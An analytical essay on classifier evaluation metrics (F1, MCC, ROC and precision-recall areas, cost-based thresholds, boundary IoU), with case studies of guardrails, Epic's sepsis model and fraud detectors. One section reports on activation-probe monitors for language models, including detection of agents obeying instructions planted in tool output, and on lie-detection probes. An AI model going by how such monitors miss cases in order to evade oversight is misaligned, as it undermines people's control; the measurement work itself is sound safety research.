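Islam and colleagues compare ARBITER with a rival guardrail, AprielGuard, on WildJailbreak, a set of attack prompts that is about 90% harmful. The F1 scores are close, at 97.6% for ARBITER and 96% for AprielGuard, but ARBITER flags 7.6% of the harmless prompts and AprielGuard flags 31%. Islam and colleagues publish these rates mostly in an appendix, and their main table gives only F1. The main comparison in their follow-up, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026),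 again ranks guardrails by F1 on the same three test sets.

### The price that each score puts on a miss

An operator who tests at the real rate of harm must still choose a threshold. Suppose the operator can also run the chatbot's classifier at a stricter threshold, with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares both thresholds with two useless policies on the same million requests. In the last row, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 200.

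| | Flag nothing | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 999 | 49,950 | 999,000 |
| Recall | 0% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Precision | undefined | 33% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.85% | 95% | 0.1% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% | 95% | 50% |
| Matthews coefficient | undefined | 0.41 | 0.13 | undefined |
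| Total cost | 200,000 | 100,999 | 59,950 | 999,000 |

An operator who maximises recall alone will flag everything, and one who maximises precision alone will flag only a few blatant cases.

F1 is meant to rule out both useless policies, and it does give them very low scores. But its formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight in the denominator, so two guardrails with the same F1 can behave very differently. On one part of *POLY-GUARD*'s social-media domain, two versions of IBM's Granite Guardian have F1 scores of 70.5% and 70.3% but recalls of 87% and 72%. On a balanced test, these figures imply that the first wrongly flags roughly 59% of safe cases and the second 32%.

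The F1 formula weights misses and false alarms equally, but the trade-off between them that maximises F1 depends on how well the classifier performs. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of harmful cases and the number of flagged cases. Flagging one more case, which has a probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The threshold that maximises F1 is a probability equal to half the best F1 the classifier can reach. If that best F1 is 0.60, the threshold is 30%, which is the right choice only if a miss is 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A worse classifier would get a lower threshold, which would be right only if a miss were even worse relative to a false alarm, although the harm to the victim is the same.

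F2, a variant of F1, counts each miss four times in the denominator. This gives recall more weight, but how much a miss lowers the score still depends on how good the classifier is.

Balanced accuracy is the same metric as the class-averaged accuracy of the early PASCAL VOC contests. Prevalence doesn't affect it, so an evaluator can compare results from test sets with different shares of harm. The loose threshold, for example, scores 95% both on the balanced test and in real traffic. The weakness of balanced accuracy, as on the camera frame, is that it can stay high despite many false alarms. Here, 49,950 false alarms lower it by only 2.5 points. One miss lowers it as much as 999 false alarms because there are 999 harmless requests for each harmful one.

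The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the system's flags and the correct answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every answer right). Unlike F1, it uses all four counts, and it is high only if both the system's flags and its passes are reliable. It reveals the many false alarms that balanced accuracy hides. For the loose threshold, MCC is 0.90 on the balanced test but 0.13 in traffic. Because MCC depends on prevalence, values from different test sets are not comparable. It is also undefined for a system that flags everything or nothing. Finally, it treats misses and false alarms as equally serious, so swapping a system's numbers of each would not change its MCC or its F1.

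In the table, F1 and the Matthews coefficient are higher at the strict threshold, and balanced accuracy is higher at the loose one. If a miss is really 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the loose threshold is the better choice. An operator who relied on F1 or the Matthews coefficient would then choose the wrong threshold, while one who relied on balanced accuracy would choose the right one partly by luck.

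### Setting the threshold from costs

It is more direct to put the costs into the decision. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Passing it costs p × cost(miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × cost(false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost(false alarm) / (cost(false alarm) + cost(miss))

If a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The usual threshold of 50% is correct only if the two errors are equally harmful. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because a correct probability already reflects it.

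The method fits cases where each extra false alarm does about the same amount of damage and somebody with the authority to decide can put a figure on the damage from a miss. An automatic filter that asks users to rephrase a request is an example. The damage assigned to each error has to include what happens after the flag, because a false alarm does much more damage when it closes somebody's account than when it triggers a polite question.

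The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. For example, 5% of the requests to which the classifier gives a 5% chance of harm must really be harmful. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests is usually miscalibrated on real traffic, because the odds of harm were 1 to 1 in its training data but are 1 to 999 in real traffic. If nothing else is wrong with the classifier, dividing its odds by 999 corrects them, so an output of 83% becomes a probability of about 0.5%. An operator who applied the 0.5% threshold to the raw output would flag nearly all requests, including those with a real chance of harm as low as 1 in 200,000.

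A model's probabilities often have errors beyond the wrong starting odds. Kang and colleagues did not use scores that depend on probabilities, because several commercial guardrails don't provide any and there is no clear evidence that the others' outputs are calibrated. Calibration errors matter more when the threshold is low. An average error of five percentage points is ten times the threshold of 0.5%.

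An operator without trustworthy probabilities can still use the costs of errors to choose a threshold. The simplest way is to take a labelled sample, weight its harmful and harmless cases to match real traffic, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. This requires that higher scores go with a greater chance of harm, and that the sample has enough harmful examples near the threshold to measure recall there. When harm is rare, the sample may have too few.

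### Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget

Sometimes the number of reviewers limits how many flags an operator can use. If a team can review 1,500 flags per million requests, the loose threshold is no use to it, however harmful a miss is, because most of the 50,900 flags will go unread. The operator then sets a maximum false positive rate and accepts the resulting recall. To do this, the operator scores a large sample of harmless requests from real traffic and places the threshold at the score that only, say, 0.1% of them exceed. The strict threshold meets that limit and gives 999 false alarms and 500 catches, a total of 1,499 flags, which is just within the team's capacity.

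A false-alarm budget doesn't require calibrated probabilities, and it is useful when people disagree about how harmful a miss is. But it doesn't limit the harm that gets through. At the strict threshold, half of the harmful requests are missed, and the operator still has to decide whether to run the chatbot anyway, hire more reviewers or find a better classifier. Because the budget limits only false alarms, a sudden wave of attacks could also fill the review queue with correctly flagged requests.

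Choosing a budget also implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one removes 48,951 false alarms but adds 450 misses, so it is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 109 times as bad as a false alarm.

This switching point is useful when people disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one party thinks it is 20 times as bad and another thinks 80, both should prefer the strict threshold, and they don't need to settle the argument. If the estimates run from 50 to 500, the choice depends on a value judgment, and whoever is accountable for the harm should make it openly instead of leaving it to F1. Medical researchers do something similar with decision curves, which plot a model's net benefit across a range of possible ratios so that readers can find the one they think is right. Net benefit is the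 model's true positives minus its false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by how bad it is relative to a miss.

### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals has been tested at a real rate of harm. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital-records software, released the model behind the alarm in 2018 to score every patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

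Wong, Otles and colleagues found that, at an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It caught the other 843, so its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. Its accuracy works out at 80%, compared with 93% for a model that never raises an alert. Its AUROC, the chance that a random sepsis case scores higher than a random other case, was only 0.63. The model identified 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time and whom an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

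Epic had reported much better results because it defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version beat the first at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. When each site's threshold was set to give a recall of 60%, precision was between 13% and 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC (0.92) but a precision of 20%, while Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC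 of 0.85 and a precision of 26%. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients in the analysis (6.4% against 1.8%), and the Bayes formula closely reproduces both precisions.

The threshold that gave a recall of 60% was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could get an alarm that performs very differently. Precision also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and if each score counts as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4%.

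Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals before deciding whether to use it. The AUROC was high, at 0.89, but sepsis occurred in only 2.9% of visits. A threshold that balanced recall against the false positive rate gave a recall of 82%, a false positive rate of 19% and a precision of 11%, or about nine flagged patients for each real case. At that prevalence, giving the two rates equal weight treats one miss as being as bad as about 33 false alarms. A hospital that weighs misses and false alarms differently should choose another threshold. It can't infer the weighting from the threshold score itself, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

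Wong, Currey and colleagues cite Epic's count from August 2025, when 95 organisations used the improved second version of the model and more than 100 still used the first. The second version's recall of 60% excludes people who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice because the model can't score them reliably. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, recall there is 42%.

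## Comparing models with ROC and precision-recall curves

An operator runs a model at one threshold, but a developer choosing between two models often doesn't know yet what that threshold will be. Developers therefore usually plot each model's results at every threshold as a curve and compare the areas under the curves. But the area averages over many thresholds nobody would use, so the model with the larger area can perform worse at the threshold the operator uses.

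### How to draw the curves

Suppose a classifier scores twelve requests, and the two harmful ones get the second and seventh highest scores. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has one point for each threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at a threshold so high that the classifier flags nothing, and the threshold then drops past one request at a time. Passing one of the ten harmless requests moves the curve right by 0.1, and passing one of the two harmful requests moves it up by 0.5. The curve ends in the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything.

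The area under this curve, AUROC, is 0.70. It equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Here the harmful request scores higher in 14 of the 20 possible pairs. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 at any prevalence.

The precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall. When the threshold passes the first harmful request, one of two flags is correct (50%), and when it passes the second, two of seven are (29%). The mean of these two values, 0.39, is the average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random classifier's AUPRC equals the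 prevalence. This baseline would be about 0.17 on these twelve requests and 0.001 in traffic with one harmful request per thousand, so an AUPRC means little without the prevalence.

Software can also get the area under a precision-recall curve wrong by joining points with straight lines. Straight lines are correct on a ROC plot, but on a precision-recall plot they usually overstate the area, because precision tends to fall quickly at first and then level off. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which the classifier has one known point, at 2% recall and 100% precision. Joining that point to the end of the curve with a straight line gives an AUPRC of 0.50. The correct method, which interpolates the true and false positive counts between the points and then calculates precision, gives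 0.031.

### Two models whose curves cross

Consider two classifiers whose ROC curves consist of straight lines. Model A's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.70) to (1, 1). Model B's runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.95) to (1, 1). Adding up the areas under the line segments gives

AUROC of A = 0.0035 + 0.8415 = 0.845

AUROC of B = 0.0005 + 0.04725 + 0.8775 = 0.925

| | Model A | Model B |
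|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.845 | 0.925 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 70% | 10% |
| Recall at a 10% false positive rate | 73% | 95% |
| AUPRC, half the cases harmful | 0.889 | 0.894 |
| AUPRC, 1 in 1,000 harmful | 0.047 | 0.009 |

If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, A is the better choice, although a developer comparing the models by AUROC would choose B. At that rate, A finds 70% of the harmful requests and B finds 10%. In a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, both models raise 9,990 false alarms, but A catches 700 harmful requests and B catches 100.

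The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 7.6%. A is better below that rate and B is better above it. Rates above the crossing make up more than 92% of the horizontal axis, so they dominate the average. In half of the range AUROC averages over, the classifier flags more than half of all harmless requests.

However, at a 10% false positive rate, B misses 250 fewer harmful requests than A does at its 1% setting (50 instead of 300) and raises about 90,000 more false alarms. B is therefore the better choice if the operator can tolerate that many false alarms and a miss is more than about 360 times as bad as a false alarm. The areas under the curves don't account for how much worse a miss is, so they can't determine which model to use.

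Davis and Goadrich prove that, on a given test set, if one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, so does its precision-recall curve. This is because, at any recall, the model with fewer false alarms has both the lower false positive rate and the higher precision. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC therefore matters only when the curves cross, with each model better at some thresholds.

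### The case for precision-recall curves when positives are rare

When positives are rare, false alarms that barely move a point on the ROC plot can greatly reduce precision, as they did for the chatbot's classifier. This is the argument for using precision-recall curves. Davis and Goadrich compare two algorithms for detecting cancer whose ROC curves look similar and close to perfect. The precision-recall plot shows that one algorithm is clearly better and that both have a lot of room to improve.

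Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that ROC plots of imbalanced data can mislead readers about how reliable a classifier's flags will be, because a point on the ROC plot stays where it is when positives become rarer.

Both arguments are sound about what a reader can see in a plot, but it doesn't follow that developers should choose the model with the larger AUPRC whenever positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich show that the two areas can rank models differently. In their example with 20 positives and 2,000 harmless cases, one curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. They use this example to prove that optimising one area doesn't necessarily optimise the other, but this doesn't establish which of the two models is better.

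### McDermott's objection

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this further step is a mistake. Their first theorem rewrites both areas as averages over the positives. Take each positive in turn, set the threshold t at its score, and work out two numbers: the false positive rate, and the flag rate, which is the share of all cases that score above t. Then

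AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

The second formula follows from Bayes' rule, because the expression inside the average, multiplied by (1 − prevalence), is the share of flags that are false. The important difference is that AUPRC divides the false positive rate by the flag rate, while AUROC weights it equally at every threshold. The flag rate is small at high thresholds and close to 1 at low ones, so the same false positive rate lowers AUPRC much more at a high threshold.

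The second theorem applies this to ranking mistakes, in which a positive is ranked immediately below a harmless case. Correcting a mistake means swapping the two. McDermott and colleagues prove that every correction raises AUROC by the same amount, and state that a correction raises AUPRC more when the two cases have higher scores. The list of twelve requests contains two such mistakes.

| | AUROC | Average precision | Requests to flag to catch both harmful ones |
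|---|---|---|---|
| Original list (2nd and 7th) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 7 |
| Correct the upper mistake (1st and 7th) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Correct the lower mistake (2nd and 6th) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 6 |

The upper correction raises average precision about ten times as much as the lower one. The rule about AUPRC has exceptions on finite lists, at least when average precision is used to estimate the area. If a list starts with nine harmless cases, followed by eleven harmful ones, one harmless and one harmful, correcting the lower mistake raises average precision more than twice as much as correcting the upper one. A working classifier rarely produces such a list, because it would have to give its highest scores to harmless cases.

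McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the model, not on class imbalance. They are right about the choice, but prevalence does affect how strongly AUPRC favours the top of the list. At model A's 1% false positive rate, the flag rate is 36% if half the cases are harmful and 1.07% if one in a thousand is. AUPRC divides the false positive rate by the flag rate, which multiplies it by about 3 in the first case and 94 in the second. This is why B has a slightly higher AUPRC on a balanced test, while A has a much higher one at the real rate of harm. A developer who selects by AUPRC on a balanced benchmark could therefore pick a different model from one who selects by AUPRC on real traffic.

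### Groups with different rates of harm

The third theorem is about fairness. Suppose the test data contain two groups, and the model is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower rate of positives. As that rate approaches zero, it becomes almost certain that the correction that would most raise AUPRC involves two cases from the other group, because a calibrated model gives low scores to nearly everyone in a low-prevalence group, so its mistakes there rank low.

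McDermott and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. In one version, they repeatedly made the single correction that most improved AUROC or AUPRC. In another, they shuffled scores by up to three places, kept the best of fifteen shuffles and repeated this 25 times. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the shuffling version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Each group had only 100 or 200 cases, so the 1% group had just one or two positives per dataset. Repeating the procedure on 20 random datasets makes the direction of the effect credible, but not its size.

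They then trained models on four public datasets common in fairness research, including records of criminal defendants and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a higher overall AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than models with a higher overall AUROC did. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but AUPRC mildly favoured the higher-prevalence group where prevalences differed more. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905, p = 0.002), though there were only eight comparisons and none of the prevalence ratios came near the ratio of five in the artificial data. The experiments support the direction of the bias that the theorem predicts, but a developer whose groups have similar rates of harm has little reason to expect it.

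### Low-scored positives

The second theorem matters most for a safety evaluation. When misses are very harmful, an operator will set a low threshold, and the classifier will catch the blatant cases. The remaining misses will be positives with low scores, such as a harmful request in innocent language or a half-hidden pedestrian. Moving these up the list is the most useful improvement a developer can make, but it generally raises AUPRC the least. In the list of twelve requests, an operator who must catch both harmful ones has to flag seven. Correcting the upper mistake raises average precision from 0.39 to 0.64 but doesn't reduce that number, while correcting the lower mistake removes one false alarm.

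McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses do serious harm, when nobody knows yet how people will use the model, and when several groups must benefit equally. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious error and fairness between groups isn't at issue, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. Their advice against AUPRC when misses are serious follows from their theorems, but their advice in favour of AUROC is weaker. A correction anywhere in the list raises AUROC by the same amount, even if it is far from any threshold the operator would choose. An operator for whom misses are serious, and who has a limited number of reviewers, could still end up with model B and a recall of 10%.

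In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, the medical statisticians Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) also defend AUROC. They see no reason to call it misleading when positives are rare, because it measures only how well a model separates the two classes and was never meant to reflect how serious different errors are. For the same reason, they say, no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. For example, dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 wouldn't change its AUROC, but doctors who followed the model would then operate too cautiously on everyone. They object to AUPRC because it has no clear interpretation and mixes class separation with prevalence.

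### The older claim in recent papers

McDermott and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The papers most often misattributed the claim to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data but not the area under it.

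Recent work still favors AUPRC over AUROC for rare classes, despite criticism of that preference. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance and presents AUPRC as the more direct measure of performance on the rare class. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects its classifier by the highest AUPRC because many abnormalities in scans are rare. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on finding a rare heart condition, gives a better reason for using AUPRC, which is that a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. It also warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalence, and reports AUROC as well.

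In *VAE-Inf*, Wu, Han and Yuan (2026) tested fraud detectors on credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They call AUPRC the most informative metric under severe imbalance, but also report errors at fixed operating points. The table gives their results. The last two columns use thresholds they set on separate validation data.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall at the 1% false-positive setting | False positive rate at the 90% recall setting |
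|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-Inf | 0.975 | 0.856 | 90% | 4.6% |
| DeepSAD | 0.955 | 0.841 | 89% | 14.4% |
| PReNet | 0.980 | 0.705 | 90% | 6.8% |

DeepSAD has a far higher AUPRC than PReNet. Yet at the 1% setting the two differ by only one fraud out of about 100 in the test set, and at the 90% setting DeepSAD raises roughly 8,000 false alarms to PReNet's 4,000. AUROC correctly ranks PReNet above DeepSAD, but it also ranks PReNet above VAE-Inf, which needs the fewest false alarms at the 90% setting. All these rates are rough because there are so few frauds, but the operating points let a developer weigh frauds caught against false alarms, which neither AUPRC nor AUROC does.

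### Alarms that read a model's activations

In October 2026 Gao audited monitors for language models in several settings, three of which gave detection results. The monitors use a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). The three tasks were to recognise high-stakes requests, to predict whether a model would refuse a request, and to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output.

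Gao set each threshold on separate data to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%, then measured the results on the test data. The comparison monitors in the table had no access to activations.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Realised false-alarm rate, 5% setting | Recall, 5% setting | Realised false-alarm rate, 10% setting | Recall, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, without activations | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
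| High-stakes requests, with activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals, without activations | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Refusals, with activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Planted instructions, mean activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Planted instructions, final activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |

The monitor missed 36% of the high-stakes requests at the 5% setting, despite an AUROC of 0.957. In the third setting, a secondary monitor that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 positive cases. Gao calculated its AUROC over single attempts by the agent but its recall over cases of up to ten attempts each, so part of the gap comes from the change of unit. At the 10% setting, the secondary monitor detected four cases, while the final-activation monitor, which had a lower AUROC,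 detected twenty but raised far more false alarms.

Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases, so he labels the third result as having insufficient support. Even if there had been two more cases and the monitor had caught both, its recall would have been only 5%. A more serious limit is that this setting covers one agent model and one kind of attack. Gao also didn't choose his settings at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often activation monitors fail.

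In the first two settings, adding activations clearly improved detection at low false-alarm rates, so he does not conclude that such monitors are useless. For high-stakes requests at the 5% setting, recall rose by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43), while AUROC rose by less than 0.02. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have underestimated both the improvement and the misses that remained.

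### What to report instead

Once the operator has a false-alarm budget, the most useful comparison is each model's recall at that false positive rate, which immediately separates models A and B. Both numbers have to appear together, because recall alone can make a detector that is worse than guessing look good. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes for detecting lies by language models. One probe had a recall of 76% on a dataset where its AUROC was only 0.31. They didn't report its false positive rate, but the two figures imply that it flagged at least about 58% of the honest answers. Recall can't fall as the false positive rate rises, so if the probe had reached 76% recall while flagging fewer honest answers, its AUROC would have been above 0.31. Moustafa and colleagues were studying how models represent lies, and they leave strict limits on false positives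 to future work.

Operators who think in terms of wasted reviews can set a limit on the share of flags that are false. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) measures the recall a classifier can reach within such a limit. With this kind of limit, the test data must match the real prevalence, or the evaluator must correct for the difference.

If the budget is known only roughly, a partial area is a reasonable supplement. It averages recall over a limited range of false positive rates. From 0% to 10%, for example, model A averages 68% and model B 48%, even though B's recall at exactly 10% is 22 points higher than A's. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial areas altogether. They argue that a fixed limit on one error rate ignores prevalence and the other error rate, and so has no basis in the consequences of a decision. Their objection is strongest when someone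 picks the range by convention. When the number of reviewers limits the false alarms, the range reflects a real constraint, although recall at that limit is then easier to interpret than the partial area.

Gao also tried training the refusal monitor to maximise the partial area up to 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, so AUROC and performance at an operating point can move in opposite directions. The experiment doesn't show that training on a partial area reliably helps, because Gao had already seen the test results when he tried it, and a separate attempt aimed at the 5% setting reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

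Finally, evaluators should report the false positive rate that the chosen threshold produces on new data. In Gao's third setting, thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate below 10% produced rates between 18.7% and 20%. In the first setting, the threshold meant to keep it below 5% produced a rate of only 0.7%, partly because Gao had few harmless cases for setting the threshold and chose cautiously. The 64% recall in that setting was therefore measured at a false positive rate of 0.7%, and a looser threshold might have caught more while staying within the 5% limit.

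The new data should also differ from the data used to set the threshold in the ways that data from real use will. On the credit-card transactions, the false positive rates in *VAE-Inf*'s validation and test data differed by an average of only 0.03 percentage points, but both sets came from the same collection of transactions. When Gao tested his agent monitors on user tasks that he had kept out of the data used to set thresholds, the false-alarm rate almost doubled.

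## Measuring errors at object boundaries

Recall and the false positive rate measure whether a system finds objects, not how accurately it outlines them. A rough outline is often enough, as when a car only has to brake for a pedestrian. But a car passing 30 centimetres from a kerb needs the kerb's exact position, and a delivery robot near the edge of a drivable surface needs the exact position of that edge. A doctor planning radiotherapy for a tumour beside a nerve needs to locate the tumour's edge to within a few millimetres. IoU and Dice measure such errors poorly because the same edge error lowers them a lot on a small object and hardly at all on a large one.

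### A two-pixel shift at three sizes

Suppose the true object is a square with sides of s pixels, and the predicted mask is the same square shifted d pixels to the right. The two squares share s × (s − d) pixels and together cover s × (s + d), so

IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

For a square object, a two-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.67 when the side is 10 pixels, 0.96 when it is 100 and 0.99 when it is 500. Area grows with the square of the side, while boundary length grows in proportion to the side, so the strip of wrong pixels along the edge is a smaller share of a larger object. When the side is 500 pixels, a ten-pixel shift still gives an IoU of 0.96.

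*Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) found no sign that human annotators are less exact about large objects, which would have justified IoU's greater tolerance for boundary errors on them. The paper shows two outlines each of a fridge and a wing from LVIS, a set of carefully annotated photographs. The fridge has more than 100 times the area of the wing, and the two outlines differ by a similar distance on both objects. Yet the IoU between the outlines is 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing. Requiring a higher IoU for every object wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reject small objects for errors that even careful annotators make.

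### Boundary IoU

Cheng and colleagues' alternative compares only the parts of the masks near their edges. The evaluator picks a band width w and then:

1. keeps the pixels of the true mask that lie within w pixels of its contour
2. does the same with the predicted mask
3. calculates the IoU of the two bands.

If G and P are the bands from the true and predicted masks, then

Boundary IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|

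For the shifted square, Boundary IoU is (2w − d) / (2w + d) if d is no larger than w and the side is at least 2w + d. Within those limits, the score doesn't depend on the square's size. With a 15-pixel band, the two-pixel shift scores 0.88 at sides of both 100 and 500 pixels. At a side of 10 pixels, the band covers the whole square, so Boundary IoU equals the ordinary IoU of 0.67.

Cheng and colleagues tested Boundary IoU on LVIS masks with five kinds of error, made by resizing the masks, shifting them, adding noise to their outlines, simplifying the outlines or cutting holes. For an error of fixed size, IoU kept rising with object size, while Boundary IoU stayed nearly flat on large objects and matched IoU on small ones.

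They also shrank true masks to 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged them again, which barely changes small objects but makes the outlines of large ones blobby. They scored the results by average precision, which here depends on how many masks overlap the true ones closely enough to pass a series of cut-offs. On large objects in the Cityscapes street scenes, average precision was 91.4 with ordinary IoU as the measure of overlap and 55.9 with the boundary version. On small objects, it was 98.4 with both.

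Boundary IoU can miss errors in an object's interior. If the true object is a disc and the system marks only a ring along its edge, exactly as thick as the band that Boundary IoU compares, the score is a perfect 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend taking the lower of IoU and Boundary IoU for each object.

### Measuring the distance between two boundaries

Boundary IoU is a ratio, so an engineer can't read a clearance in centimetres from it. Distance scores use the distance from each point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other. The evaluator measures in both directions, because measuring only from the true boundary to the predicted one can miss a stray predicted patch far from the object. There are four common ways to summarise the distances.

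- **Normalised surface distance (NSD)** is the share of the two boundaries that lies within a tolerance τ of the other:

  NSD = (length of true boundary within τ of the predicted one + length of predicted boundary within τ of the true one) / total length of both

- **Hausdorff distance** is the largest distance in either direction:

  HD = max(largest distance from true to predicted, largest distance from predicted to true)

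- **The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95)** replaces each of those two maxima with the smallest distance that covers at least 95% of the boundary.

- **Mean average surface distance (MASD)** is the average distance in each direction, averaged over the two directions.

In three-dimensional scans, surface area replaces length. Of the four metrics, NSD is the only one where higher is better. The other three are measured in pixels or millimetres.

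For the square shifted by two pixels, the Hausdorff distance is two pixels at all three sizes. NSD is 100% with a tolerance of two pixels and 50% with a tolerance of one, also at every size. This jump is a weakness of NSD. Cheng and colleagues criticise an older boundary score for the same behaviour, because a tiny change in the error can move the result from nearly perfect to very poor. Plotting NSD at several tolerances shows the jump.

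### A short gap and a stray pixel

HD95 discards the largest 5% of distances from each boundary because a single mislabelled pixel, in the prediction or the annotation, can determine the whole Hausdorff distance. But the discarded distances can also include safety-relevant errors.

Suppose a stretch of road, seen from above, is 40 metres long and 10 metres wide, so its boundary is 100 metres long. One system marks it perfectly except along three metres of kerb, where its "drivable" region extends half a metre onto the pavement. Another marks the road perfectly but also labels as drivable a 10-centimetre cell in a garden 12 metres from the road.

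| Score | Bulge over the kerb | Stray cell in the garden |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.5 m | about 12 m |
| HD95 | 0 | 0 |
| MASD | 1.5 cm | 2.4 cm |
| NSD, 10 cm tolerance | 97% | 99.8% |
| Longest stretch of predicted boundary outside the tolerance | 3.8 m | 0.4 m |

HD95 gives both systems a perfect score, even though the first could send a wheel over the kerb where somebody is standing. The full Hausdorff distance registers the bulge, but it makes the harmless cell look 24 times worse. MASD also ranks the two systems in the wrong order. NSD ranks them correctly, but a score of 97% would alarm few readers.

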